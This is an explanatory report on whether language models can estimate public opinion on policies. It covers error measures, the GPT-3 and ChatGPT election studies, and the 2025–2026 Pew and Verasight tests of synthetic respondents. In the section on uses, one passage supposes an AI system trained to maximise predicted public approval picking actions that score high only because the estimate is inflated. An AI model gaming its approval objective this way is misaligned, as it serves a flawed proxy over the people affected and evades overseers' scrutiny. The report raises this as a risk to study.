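# Can language models reliably estimate how populations will feel about policies?

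## What is being estimated, and how an estimate is scored

Silicon sampling is the practice of asking a language model to answer survey questions in place of human respondents. Lisa Argyle and five colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 with simulated American voters, and market researchers, campaigns and some polling companies have since adopted it. It appeals mainly because it saves money and time. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. A model can produce thousands of answers in minutes for very little money. Whether those answers are good enough depends on what they are used to estimate, and people who discuss the method often want to estimate different things.

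### One policy question, 1,500 personas

In June 2025 the survey company Verasight polled 1,500 American adults. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, tried to reproduce the results with a language model. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the outcome. For each respondent, Morris wrote a persona, a short description of the person the model should answer as. The published example is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, an income between $50,000 and $75,000, moderate views and a preference for independents. Morris prompted the model with the persona, a question and a list of allowed answers, and told it to return one of those answers word for word.

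One question was whether cities should lose some of their power to pass local zoning rules, so that developers can build more apartments and townhouses, or whether the rules should stay as they are. The permitted answers were to limit the rules, to keep them unchanged, or "don't know/not sure". For each prompt, the model answers as one persona, called a synthetic respondent, and returns a single phrase. Morris ran the prompt for all 1,500 personas, weighted the synthetic answers exactly like the human ones, and calculated the share that gave each answer.

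The topline is the result for the whole population. The model's topline was 59% for limiting zoning rules, 41% for keeping them and 0% undecided. Among the real respondents, the figures were 28%, 43% and 29%. The model put the wrong side ahead and missed the undecided respondents. Guessing where the undecided would end up can't fully explain its estimate, because even if all of them favoured limiting the rules, support would reach only 57%.

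Morris chose this question because the debate behind it was newer than the model's training data. This makes it an out-of-sample test, meaning the model cannot have seen the answers. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so the example is more useful for showing how the procedure works than for judging how well it works today.

Researchers can also ask a model directly what share of the public would choose each answer, without using personas. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The study used pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to continue text, and the same model after further training as an assistant. The assistant versions were poor at playing personas. The largest of them put about 43% of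 the answers on the wrong option when playing personas, and about 19% when asked for the shares directly. The same model can look useless or fairly accurate depending on how it is asked, which partly explains why published results differ so much.

Personas also differ in how much they contain. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's record, which can be long. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) added each respondent's turnout history and opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs to their personas.

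### Four meanings of "how people will feel"

The zoning poll recorded current opinion, meaning how a representative sample answers a particular wording now. An estimate of current opinion can be tested against a real survey that uses the same wording at about the same time. Even this target is hard to define precisely. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, and notes that the number of ballots cast for a candidate is a much more solid quantity than the percentage of people who would vote for that candidate today. Most policy questions never get a ballot count, so the survey has to serve as the truth, including any distortions from its wording and sampling.

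Considered opinion is what people think after they have received information about a question and discussed it. The woman in Florida may never have thought about zoning. After a weekend with housing economists and worried homeowners, she might have a firm view, and it might differ from the one she would have given on the phone. A deliberative poll measures considered opinion by surveying a random panel before and after such a process. A fair test of a model would score the predicted change as well as the final answers, because when few people change their minds, a model can do well on the final answers by repeating the "before" figures.

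An estimate can also be about people's opinion after they have lived under the policy, when the apartments have been built and the parking is gone, or the rent is lower. To test such an estimate, someone has to record the prediction, wait for the policy to take effect, and survey the people it affected. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) set up a similar test for behaviour rather than opinion. Imam predicted how riders will respond to a planned metro closure and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the prediction, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. The closure has not happened yet, so the prediction cannot be scored.

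Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually on a scale up to 10. It is different from their opinion of a policy, since someone can hate the new buildings and be as satisfied with life as before. Comparing predicted ratings with real ones tests whether a model can predict who is satisfied. Whether it can predict a policy's effect on their satisfaction is a separate and harder question, and testing that requires comparing people who experienced the policy with similar people who did not.

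A model that estimates one of these targets accurately can still be wrong about the others. If its estimate of 40% support matches today's polls exactly, but support rises to 55% after a panel deliberates, the estimate is 15 points too low as a measure of considered opinion. Comparing it with ordinary polls would not reveal this error.

### Three uses

Most often, a party, ministry or company uses the estimate as advice when deciding what to do. Decision-makers who find the result odd can ignore it or pay for a real poll. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about one such use, simulated focus groups for election campaigns.

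Another use is to help people oversee an AI system. When the system proposes an action, a model estimates how the affected public would judge it, and the overseers look more closely at actions that are likely to be unwelcome. An estimate of only the average reaction will not flag an action that harms a small group and mildly pleases everyone else.

Developers can also use the estimate as an AI system's objective, by training or instructing the system to choose whatever scores highest on predicted approval. The estimate can then take effect without anyone looking at it. The system also searches for high scores, and an action can score high either because people would like it or because the estimate is too high.

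### Measures of error

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between estimate and truth, ignoring its direction. For errors e₁ to eₙ, it is (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n. In the zoning poll, the three answers were off by 31, 2 and 29 points, so the mean absolute error was 20.7 points. The same model's error was about 4 points for approval of Trump, a question with a long history and obvious party lines.

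Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared gap, √((e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n). Squaring gives large misses more weight. For the zoning poll, this error is 24.5 points.

Neither number measures whether the errors lean one way. That requires the average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other. The square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the average signed error plus the variance of the errors. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* gives a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points for synthetic estimates of the winning margins and an average lean of 5.7 points towards the Republicans. Nearly half of the squared error therefore came from this lean, which averaging over more races would not have removed.

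Several studies use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps across all answer options. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. For the zoning poll, that share is 31%.

All of these compare totals. Researchers can also check whether each synthetic respondent gives the same answer as the real person it is based on. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) separates this individual accuracy from the match between overall shares, and notes that researchers usually score both one question at a time. A model could pass either check and still be wrong about which opinions the same person tends to hold.

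### Errors that cancel

In this example, which uses invented figures, a model has to estimate support for a policy in two groups of equal size, A and B.

| | Real support | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Group B | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Topline | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The topline error is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size: ½ × 15 + ½ × (−15) = 0. Checking only the topline would therefore miss that each subgroup estimate, the result for one part of the population, is wrong by 15 points. It would also miss that the model reversed the order of the groups, so the group that likes the policy less appears to support it more.

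Errors in the group estimates matter even to someone who cares only about totals, because whether they cancel out depends on the mix of people. In a town where group B makes up four fifths of the population, real support is 56%, but the model's group estimates give a total of 47%, which wrongly implies that the policy lacks majority support.

Real errors also offset each other, though less exactly. In Morris's test, the model overstated disapproval of Trump by 15 points among Black respondents (85% instead of 70%) and understated it by 20 points in the "other race" category (40% instead of 60%). The average subgroup error was 8 points, twice the topline error.

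Two further measures deal with groups. The first, the direction of group differences, is how often the model correctly places a group above or below the national figure. Imam counts only differences too large to be sampling noise, which are those greater than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the national share and n is the number of people surveyed in the group. With a national share of 50% and 100 people surveyed in the group, the threshold is 9.8 points, so a group at 58% would not be counted.

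The other is compression, where predicted answers vary less than the real ones, or predicted differences between groups are smaller than the real ones. In the invented example, the real gap is 20 points and the predicted gap is 10, so the model has halved the gap as well as reversing it.

Compression of answers and compression of group differences are separate problems. The evidence on answers is consistent. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that silicon samples always understated the variance of human opinion, keeping about 24% of it, so the spread was roughly half as wide as the real one. The findings on group differences conflict. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size, while the assistant versions roughly doubled them. Verasight's Senate test also found that the differences shrank, but Smith (2026),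 in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they were exaggerated.

A model's answers can vary too little within groups and differ too much between them. For example, a model might give nearly every Democrat one answer and nearly every Republican another. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured this as the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers.

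### Intervals and their coverage

Pollsters usually attach a 95% confidence interval to an estimate. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value, and over many questions it should be about 95%.

Synthetic samples make it easy to get this wrong. For the model's 59% in the zoning poll, based on 1,500 answers, the usual formula gives an interval of about 56.5% to 61.5%, but the human figure was 28%. A million personas would shrink the interval to a tenth of a point on either side of 59% without bringing it closer to the truth, because the formula accounts only for random variation among the model's answers, not the model's bias. Gligorić describes a safer method, in which the researcher measures the bias on a small group of real respondents and subtracts it from the model's average. In the illustrated case, combining 100 people with 10,000 model answers gives about the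 same precision as surveying 115 people.

### Why a score needs a baseline

An error of 5 points can be good or bad, depending on how well a simpler method would have done. For the zoning question, the simplest method is to assign a third of the public to each of the three answers, which gives a mean absolute error of 6.4 points, compared with the model's 20.7. In the invented example, assigning the national 50% to both groups gives an error of 10 points for each, which is also smaller than the model's.

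Chen and colleagues compared language models' predictions of individual answers with more demanding baselines. One was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, and the others were regressions on the same traits. On American attitudes, the best of four language models and the table each got 59% of answers right, while a logistic regression got 62%. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models got between 17% and 28% right, and the table got about 39%. Yet the same models closely reproduced the overall American distributions when asked for probabilities instead of single answers.

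The table in that comparison was built from thousands of human answers to the same questions, which wouldn't exist for a new policy proposal. A fairer comparison there is with a statistical model that learns from earlier questions how each group tends to differ from the nation. Imam, who founded the company that sells the language model under test, fixed a baseline of this kind before training. The language model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 83% of the time, both well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The statistical baseline reached 77%, so most of the apparent skill was available without a language model, although the remaining 7.5 points were more than chance would explain. Every method in this test was given the real national result as its starting point, so none of them had to predict it.

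When a survey repeats old questions, the previous survey is the baseline that a model's estimates should beat. On results collected after the release of the model underlying Imam's system, reusing each group's last known gap was more accurate than that system. The Claude models were slightly more accurate than reusing the gap, but they are newer and may have been trained on some of those results.

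## American election surveys, 2023–2024: the first claims and the first replications

Researchers first tried silicon sampling on American voters, using GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT in early 2023. Newer models replaced both long ago, so the studies' error figures can't be carried over to current models. The studies still matter because later researchers copied their designs and because their findings conflict. The first team reported that a model reproduces the relationships between people's traits and opinions. A second team, using much the same survey and a newer model, reported that it often does not.

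### GPT-3 and three presidential elections

The American National Election Studies (ANES) survey adults around each presidential election. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) turned respondents from 2012, 2016 and 2020 into first-person personas for GPT-3. Each persona included the respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and churchgoing, and whether they discussed politics with family and friends. Because GPT-3 was a base model, the persona ended in an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers measured the probability that each candidate's name would come next.

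People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so GPT-3 alone would produce a skewed electorate. Using real respondents from the ANES corrects the mix of backgrounds. If V is the vote and B is the background, the overall result is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backgrounds. The ANES supplies P(B), so the model has to estimate only P(V | B), which is how people of a given background vote.

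Argyle and colleagues looked for what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria for it.

- People cannot tell the model's texts from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona's traits from the text.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

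They asked for repeated support across surveys and groups but set no numerical thresholds, so people can easily disagree about whether a model has passed.

For the first two criteria, they had GPT-3 list four words describing each party and mixed its lists with human ones. Judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The judges guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

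The votes came out as follows. The ANES column is what respondents reported, as a share of the two-party vote.

| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Error (points) | Personas matching their respondent's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | −1.3 | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | −4.5 | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | +6.0 | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 election was an out-of-sample test. Individual agreement was highest in that election, even though the topline was least accurate. The test was an easy one, though, because Trump was already president and the personas stated the respondent's party. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, but the rule "everyone votes for their own party" would also be right about them nearly every time. Among pure independents, agreement was between 53% and 62%, and in 2020 the correlation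 between their predicted and reported votes was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues treat independents as the one exception, and as a group that is hard for anyone to predict. They deserve more weight in a report about policies, because many policy questions have no party label.

The team's most demanding test was of the fourth criterion. They gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions from 2016 and had it predict the answer to a twelfth, repeating this until each of the twelve had been predicted. For each pair of questions, they then calculated Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the answers to the two questions are related, from 0 to 1. The values for the human and GPT-3 answers differed by 0.026 on average. The team concluded that researchers could use such models to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human respondents, or even "in the absence of human data".

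### Whose opinions, by default

By 2023, most commercial language models had been trained further to give answers like those that people had written or rated highly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) examined how this training affects the opinions a model expresses when it isn't given a persona. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of the American public, and of 60 groups within it, that chose that answer.

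Their score depends on how far apart the human and model answers are on the scale. Suppose every human answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. By total variation distance, the two models would be equally wrong.

All 60 groups, even the most unusual, resembled the general public more closely than any of the models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Human feedback made OpenAI's models worse, as a comparison of its base model davinci with the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 illustrates:

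| Match with the opinions of | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal people | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| People earning under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| People earning $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

People usually cite this study for the leftward tilt, which it did find, but the model's answers also came to match those of liberals less closely. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, including approval of Joe Biden, and no real group is that unanimous. The model had moved towards the most common liberal answer and away from the range of answers that liberals actually give.

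Feedback training does not always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models. The people who rated the answers may partly explain the effect. All nine models poorly matched several groups, including people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Demographics published by OpenAI show that almost none of the raters for an earlier model were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the data behind the commercial models are not public, so the link to the raters is a guess.

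The team tested whether a persona could override a model's liberal default, in which case the default would do little harm to silicon sampling. They used 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, describing each group in three ways and keeping whichever description worked best for each question. Most models improved modestly, but by about the same amount for every group, so they still matched some groups worse than others.

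### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, also used the ANES, with GPT-3.5 as the model. They wrote personas for 7,530 respondents from 2016 and 2020, including party and ideology, and asked the model to rate 16 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran each persona 30 times, collecting about 3.6 million ratings. The ANES had asked about 11 of the 16 groups.

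The model's average ratings put the groups in roughly the right order, from most to least liked, and each fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient standard, because a standard deviation here is around 20 points. Splitting the respondents by party and race exposed errors of 10 to 20 points. For example, synthetic Democrats rated liberals too warmly and conservatives too coldly. Humans also exaggerate how extreme other people are, so the team tried personas that began "I am" instead of "You are". This reduced the exaggeration but increased the overall error.

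The synthetic ratings also varied too little, which can lead a researcher planning a survey to recruit too few people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between partisans' feelings for their own party and for the other one has grown since 2012. The number of people needed is roughly proportional to (standard deviation / size of the change)². In the human data the change was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so 129 people give an 80% chance of detecting it. In the synthetic data the change was 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, which implies that 16 people are enough. A researcher who recruited 16 would have about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

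Bisbee and colleagues then ran the analysis that political scientists usually want from such data. A regression estimates how much a rating changes with one trait, such as age, among people who are alike on all the other recorded traits, and that estimate is the trait's coefficient. Of the coefficients from the synthetic data, 48% differed from the human ones by more than chance would explain. In 32% of those cases the sign was reversed, so about 15% of all coefficients pointed clearly the wrong way. Ideology came out best. Race, gender, age and income did much worse. (Statisticians have since used these data to test whether a small human sample can repair such errors.)

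Most of the accuracy came from the personas' political traits. Personas with only those traits did as well as the full ones, while removing them sharply raised the error in ratings of parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. A supplement, *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, gives the slope of synthetic ratings against each respondent's own, which would be 1 for a perfect match. The slope was 0.63 with the full persona but 0.09 with only age, race, gender, marital status, education and income, so a model given only those demographics could predict almost nothing about a person's ratings.

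The results also changed over time. The team ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings differed from April's by no more than random variation. OpenAI updated the model on June 25, and in July, ratings that had been 0 in April averaged 19, while those that had been 100 averaged 94. OpenAI planned to withdraw the old version that September, after which nobody outside the company would be able to repeat the original analysis.

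GPT-4 was no clear improvement on GPT-3.5, with a slope of 0.58, although the team could afford only one answer per persona and four political groups. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model that anyone can download and keep, got the averages for the two parties close to right, but 49% of its coefficients differed from the human ones. It also underestimated the hostility between the parties, whereas GPT-3.5 had overestimated it, so a user with no human data could not have known which way to correct.

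### How averages can be right and relations wrong

Age is the clearest case in the supplement. Older Americans are cooler towards the Democratic Party than younger ones, and the synthetic data reproduced this difference but somewhat exaggerated it. Older people are also more conservative, more often married and richer, and people with these traits tend to like the Republicans more. When Bisbee and colleagues compared people who were alike in these traits, older respondents in 2020 were if anything slightly warmer towards the Democrats than younger ones, but older synthetic respondents were still colder.

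The following invented ratings of the Democratic Party have the same structure. Young liberals and older conservatives each make up 30% of the population, and the other two groups 20% each.

| | Young liberals | Older liberals | Young conservatives | Older conservatives | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 70 | 75 | 20 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Model's rating | 79 | 76 | 19 | 16 | 47.5 |

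The model's topline is exact. Its estimates correctly show older people as colder toward Democrats overall, but they put the gap at 15 points (55 for younger people, 40 for older) when it is really 5 (50 and 45). Within each ideology, older people are really 5 points warmer than younger people, but the model's estimates make them 3 points colder. A party that relied on the model would wrongly conclude that age itself turns people against it. The stereotype "old people don't like Democrats" is enough to produce the model's row, and it appears in text on the internet far more often than the comparison within ideologies does.

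This partly explains why the two teams disagreed. Cramér's V compares two variables at a time and has no sign, so it cannot detect a relation that reverses once other traits are held constant. In that test, Argyle's team also gave the model eleven of each person's real answers, much more information than most personas contain. The teams used different models and questions too, so the measure is probably not the only reason they disagreed.

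### Policies, and outcomes nobody knew yet

Votes and feelings towards familiar groups are an easy test for language models. American surveys have used feeling thermometers since 1964, and Bisbee and colleagues described their own setting as favourable to the model. They searched for leaked answers in one web archive of the kind used to train Falcon and found 482 pages from the ANES website, none with the ratings they were using. That makes direct copying less likely, but the model had still been trained on years of commentary about how Democrats and Republicans feel.

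Policy questions appear only in the supplement, where GPT-3.5 answered six questions about the government's role in the economy from a 2016 international survey. On government projects to create jobs, it correctly classified 92% of the Americans who were in favour or neutral, but it also put 95% of those who were against in that group. The overall result could still look reasonable because most people do support such projects. The personas left out party and ideology, which made this test harder than the thermometer test but closer to predicting opinion on a policy that doesn't divide people by party. Later studies, such as Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, tested a wider range of questions against fresh human samples.

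The three teams also did not record any estimates before the true results existed. David Wingate, who co-wrote the GPT-3 study, told The Daily Universe in *BYU study suggests AI can predict election outcomes* that the team "could absolutely rerun" its experiments for the 2024 election. Verasight cites a 2024 journal article in which a model's estimates for the 2020 election had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual results by state. Repeating each state's 2016 result would have done at least as well.

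## Pew and Verasight tests on new policy questions, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, two American polling organisations tested newer models against recent surveys, using many more policy questions than the election studies had. Pew Research Center, a non-profit, published one large study in September 2026. Verasight published five reports between August 2025 and June 2026, beginning with the zoning poll.

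Pew's assessment was mostly negative. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also made some answers look nearly universal, which can mislead a government even when the leading answer is right. If 70% of people support a policy but 97% of the twins do, the government would see only a tenth of the actual opposition.

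Despite their extra detail, digital twins had much the same problems that researchers had already found with simpler methods. Pew Research Center had summarised earlier studies, including its own experiments, which found that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

Pew and Verasight both have a stake in whether language models can estimate public opinion. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Pew's reputation depends on interviewing them. Two days before Pew's study came out, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) restated Pew's policy of not using AI to create or model public opinion. But Verasight has published its prompts and its error on each question, so outsiders can check where the errors might come from.

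### A synthetic poll built to succeed

Verasight's first reports used short personas, a method that a seller of synthetic panels could fairly call outdated. For the fifth report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. They called it THESEUS, and it works in four steps.

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, which records age, income, education and location but no political views.
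2. They predicted each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews.
3. They gave each profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions, such as 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know.
4. They weighted the results to match the population and compared them with what the 15,000 interviewees had said.

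The mean absolute error was 6.6 points, but it varied sevenfold between questions. This measure is hard to compare between questions with different numbers of possible answers, because the same total error gives a smaller mean when spread over six answers than over three. The last column of the table shows the total variation distance (the mean absolute error times half the number of answers) for 12 of the 16 questions.

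| Question | Possible answers | Mean absolute error (points) | Answers on the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Approval of Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Is the Iran operation a good use of taxpayers' money? | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
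| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 16% |
| Higher taxes on companies and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Tax cuts, social spending or the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Considering a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Having heard of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The tax question scores better than average on the usual measure but worse than the deportation question on the other. Some of its misplaced answers may only have moved between "strongly" and "somewhat" support, which matters less than moving from support to opposition.

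The results at the top of the table are good. THESEUS missed by about 2 points per answer, while chance alone would put a real poll of 1,000 people off by roughly 1 point on such questions. But it had a large advantage, because the statistical models learned people's party and past vote from the same 15,000 interviews that were later used to check the estimates. Morris and colleagues note that party, ideology and vote explain over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and voting intention, so an ordinary regression on those traits should do about as well without a language model. The method is also expensive. 15,000 interviews on Verasight's panel cost around $65,000 to $70,000, more than three times the price Gligorić gives for a four-week survey.

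Part of the error at the bottom of the table may come from the prompt. Earlier models almost never answered "don't know", so the THESEUS prompt told GPT-5.4 to use that answer 2–5% of the time on presidential approval and 18–35% of the time on obscure policies. It listed DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation as topics that many Americans have never considered. Apart from the question about Venezuela, questions on those four topics had the largest errors. Deportation was one of the most covered issues in American politics at the time, so telling the model that many people had never considered it seems likely to have increased the error. Without that instruction, the model might do better on these questions, or it might again produce almost no undecided respondents.

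### Why familiar questions are easier

The obvious explanation is that pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval and almost none on zoning reform. A model trained on those results can repeat them, but it has to infer the answer to a new question from what else it has learned about the people being surveyed.

Some independent evidence suggests that familiarity helps. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied between models. If the models had been inferring how people judge such situations, their ratings should have matched people's almost as well after the rewording.

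For its fourth report, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025, then put them to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2 personas of the same people. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports a mean absolute error of 14.5 percentage points across 52 questions. The questions had about six possible answers each, so the average answer drew only 17% of respondents, not much more than the average error.

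The average error was lowest on political questions, at 12.1 points, and highest on health care, at 23.4. Estimates were among the most accurate for a question about visiting "Trump Land", a fictional theme park, with an error of 3.8 points. Pollsters are unlikely to have published much about it, but the personas included each person's 2024 vote, which is nearly enough to guess who would want to visit. The error was 2.5 points on a question about whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable.

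The errors were around 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. Neither subject is new or obscure, but a person's age, income and party are poor predictors of whether a doctor once misdiagnosed them. A model can therefore do better on a new question where opinion follows party lines than on an old one where it doesn't.

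Immigration fits this account less well. It is familiar and highly partisan, but THESEUS misplaced 14% of answers on deportation, and an earlier Verasight test found an 11.3-point error on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status. The data don't show why, but one possibility is that party indicates which way someone leans and not how far they will go. A Republican who favours more deportations may still object to deporting someone who has lived in the country for thirty years and committed no other crime, and answers to policy questions often depend on such conditions.

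Governments usually want estimates for proposals that are new, detailed and not yet associated with a party, because they can look up polls on everything else. The zoning question was about this kind of proposal.

Morris and Leff's 14.5-point average in the fourth report also leaves out the questions with the worst results. These questions let people select several answers, a format surveys often use to ask which problems a government should tackle. GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people chose.

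### More data, more personas, newer models

An optimist could reply that all this is a matter of engineering. Verasight tried most of the obvious improvements, and the results are messy.

Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In the first report, Morris tested several OpenAI models on Trump's approval and found errors ranging from 4 to 23 points. The small GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5. In the fifth report, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were about equally accurate. Averaging GPT's estimates with those of Anthropic's Claude barely changed the error, so the two models probably share most of their errors.

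More personas did nothing useful. Going from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error of THESEUS only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Giving the synthetic respondents a briefing on live news made the estimates worse for most questions. The briefing included an estimate of how the nation as a whole would answer, which the model used as a guide to each individual's answer, so the respondents' answers became more alike. National estimates did help when the researchers used them to adjust the results instead, especially on questions about recent events. They asked the model directly for the national result, then shifted every respondent's probabilities by the same amount on a logarithmic scale until the total was halfway between the simulated result and the direct estimate. This adjustment preserves the differences between individuals, but it makes the final figure depend partly on the model's direct forecast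 and less on the simulated respondents.

Information about real people helped in some tests and hurt in others. When Morris added the personas and actual answers of 50 respondents to the prompt as examples, the error on approval of Trump rose from 4 to 6 points. In the second report, Morris and colleagues combined the turnout and tariff data with an instruction to reason step by step. With GPT-5, this combination came within 1 point on voting intention for Congress but was the least accurate of the four versions they tried on approval of Trump. Choosing a version by its accuracy on voting intention would therefore have meant using the worst one for approval. Every version that did worse on approval in that test included step-by-step reasoning, but in the fifth report it was the most useful change, cutting the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

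Adding facts about people's habits produced the clearest gain in a test about coffee. In *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, Morris and Leff (2025) first gave GPT-5 personas of 1,519 adults with the usual demographic and political traits. Of the synthetic respondents, 91% drank coffee daily, compared with 56% of the real ones. The share who never drank it was zero, compared with 17% of the real respondents. The average error across the questions was 19.8 points. The researchers then added a few facts about each person's habits, such as how often they drank lattes and what they spent per week. The error fell from 20 points to 9 on a question about Starbucks prices, and from 18 to 11 on the appeal of six invented autumn drinks.

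That is a real improvement, probably because the added facts gave the model information that age and income did not. Opinions on tariffs add less when the model already has a person's party and ideology. But an error of 11 points is still poor for the autumn drinks. Four of the six had real shares between 18% and 21%, so a guess that all six were equally popular would have been off by less than 6 points.

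Other researchers have used much more personal data. One team interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built digital twins from the transcripts. Morris and colleagues consider the results mixed because the interviews improved the twins' answers to a general social survey, but did not significantly improve their performance on personality questions or economic games. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 preregistered studies, in which the average correlation between a twin's answers and its real counterpart's was only 0.20. The twins therefore account for 4% of the variation (0.20 squared) in people's answers.

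### Opposite errors in the groups

Pew and Verasight both found that estimates for groups are unreliable. Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while THESEUS put both Democrats and Republicans too close to an even split. THESEUS's average error was largest for Democrats, at 13.8 points, compared with 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Pew, by contrast, found especially large errors for Republicans.

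The way Verasight assigned political views could explain much of this. The company calls its synthetic respondents digital twins, but each one combines a real census record with predicted attitudes. Separate models predicted party, ideology and vote, each from demographics and location. That can produce combinations that are rare among real people, such as Democrats who voted for Trump and call themselves very conservative.

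Suppose a town is half Democrats who voted for Harris and half Republicans who voted for Trump, and 90% of the Democrats and 10% of the Republicans disapprove of Trump. If a researcher draws each synthetic person's party and vote separately, half of the synthetic Democrats will have voted for Trump. A model might reasonably give these contradictory people a 50% chance of disapproving, which would produce the following result.

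| | Democrats | Republicans | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real disapproval | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Synthetic disapproval | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The overall estimate is right, but the estimates for both parties have moved towards the middle. The same mechanism would change the estimates for racial groups little, because race comes from the census record and each group still gets roughly the right number of Democrats and Trump voters. Morris and colleagues report this pattern and call it paradoxical, since the model pulled the parties together but did not distort other fairly uniform groups, such as Black voters and college graduates, in the same way.

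They also estimate that 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error come from predicting attitudes and the other 3 from the language model. This split is too simple, because the 3.6 points measure only how far the predicted attitudes missed the real totals. In the invented town, the predicted totals are exactly right even though the party estimates are 20 points off.

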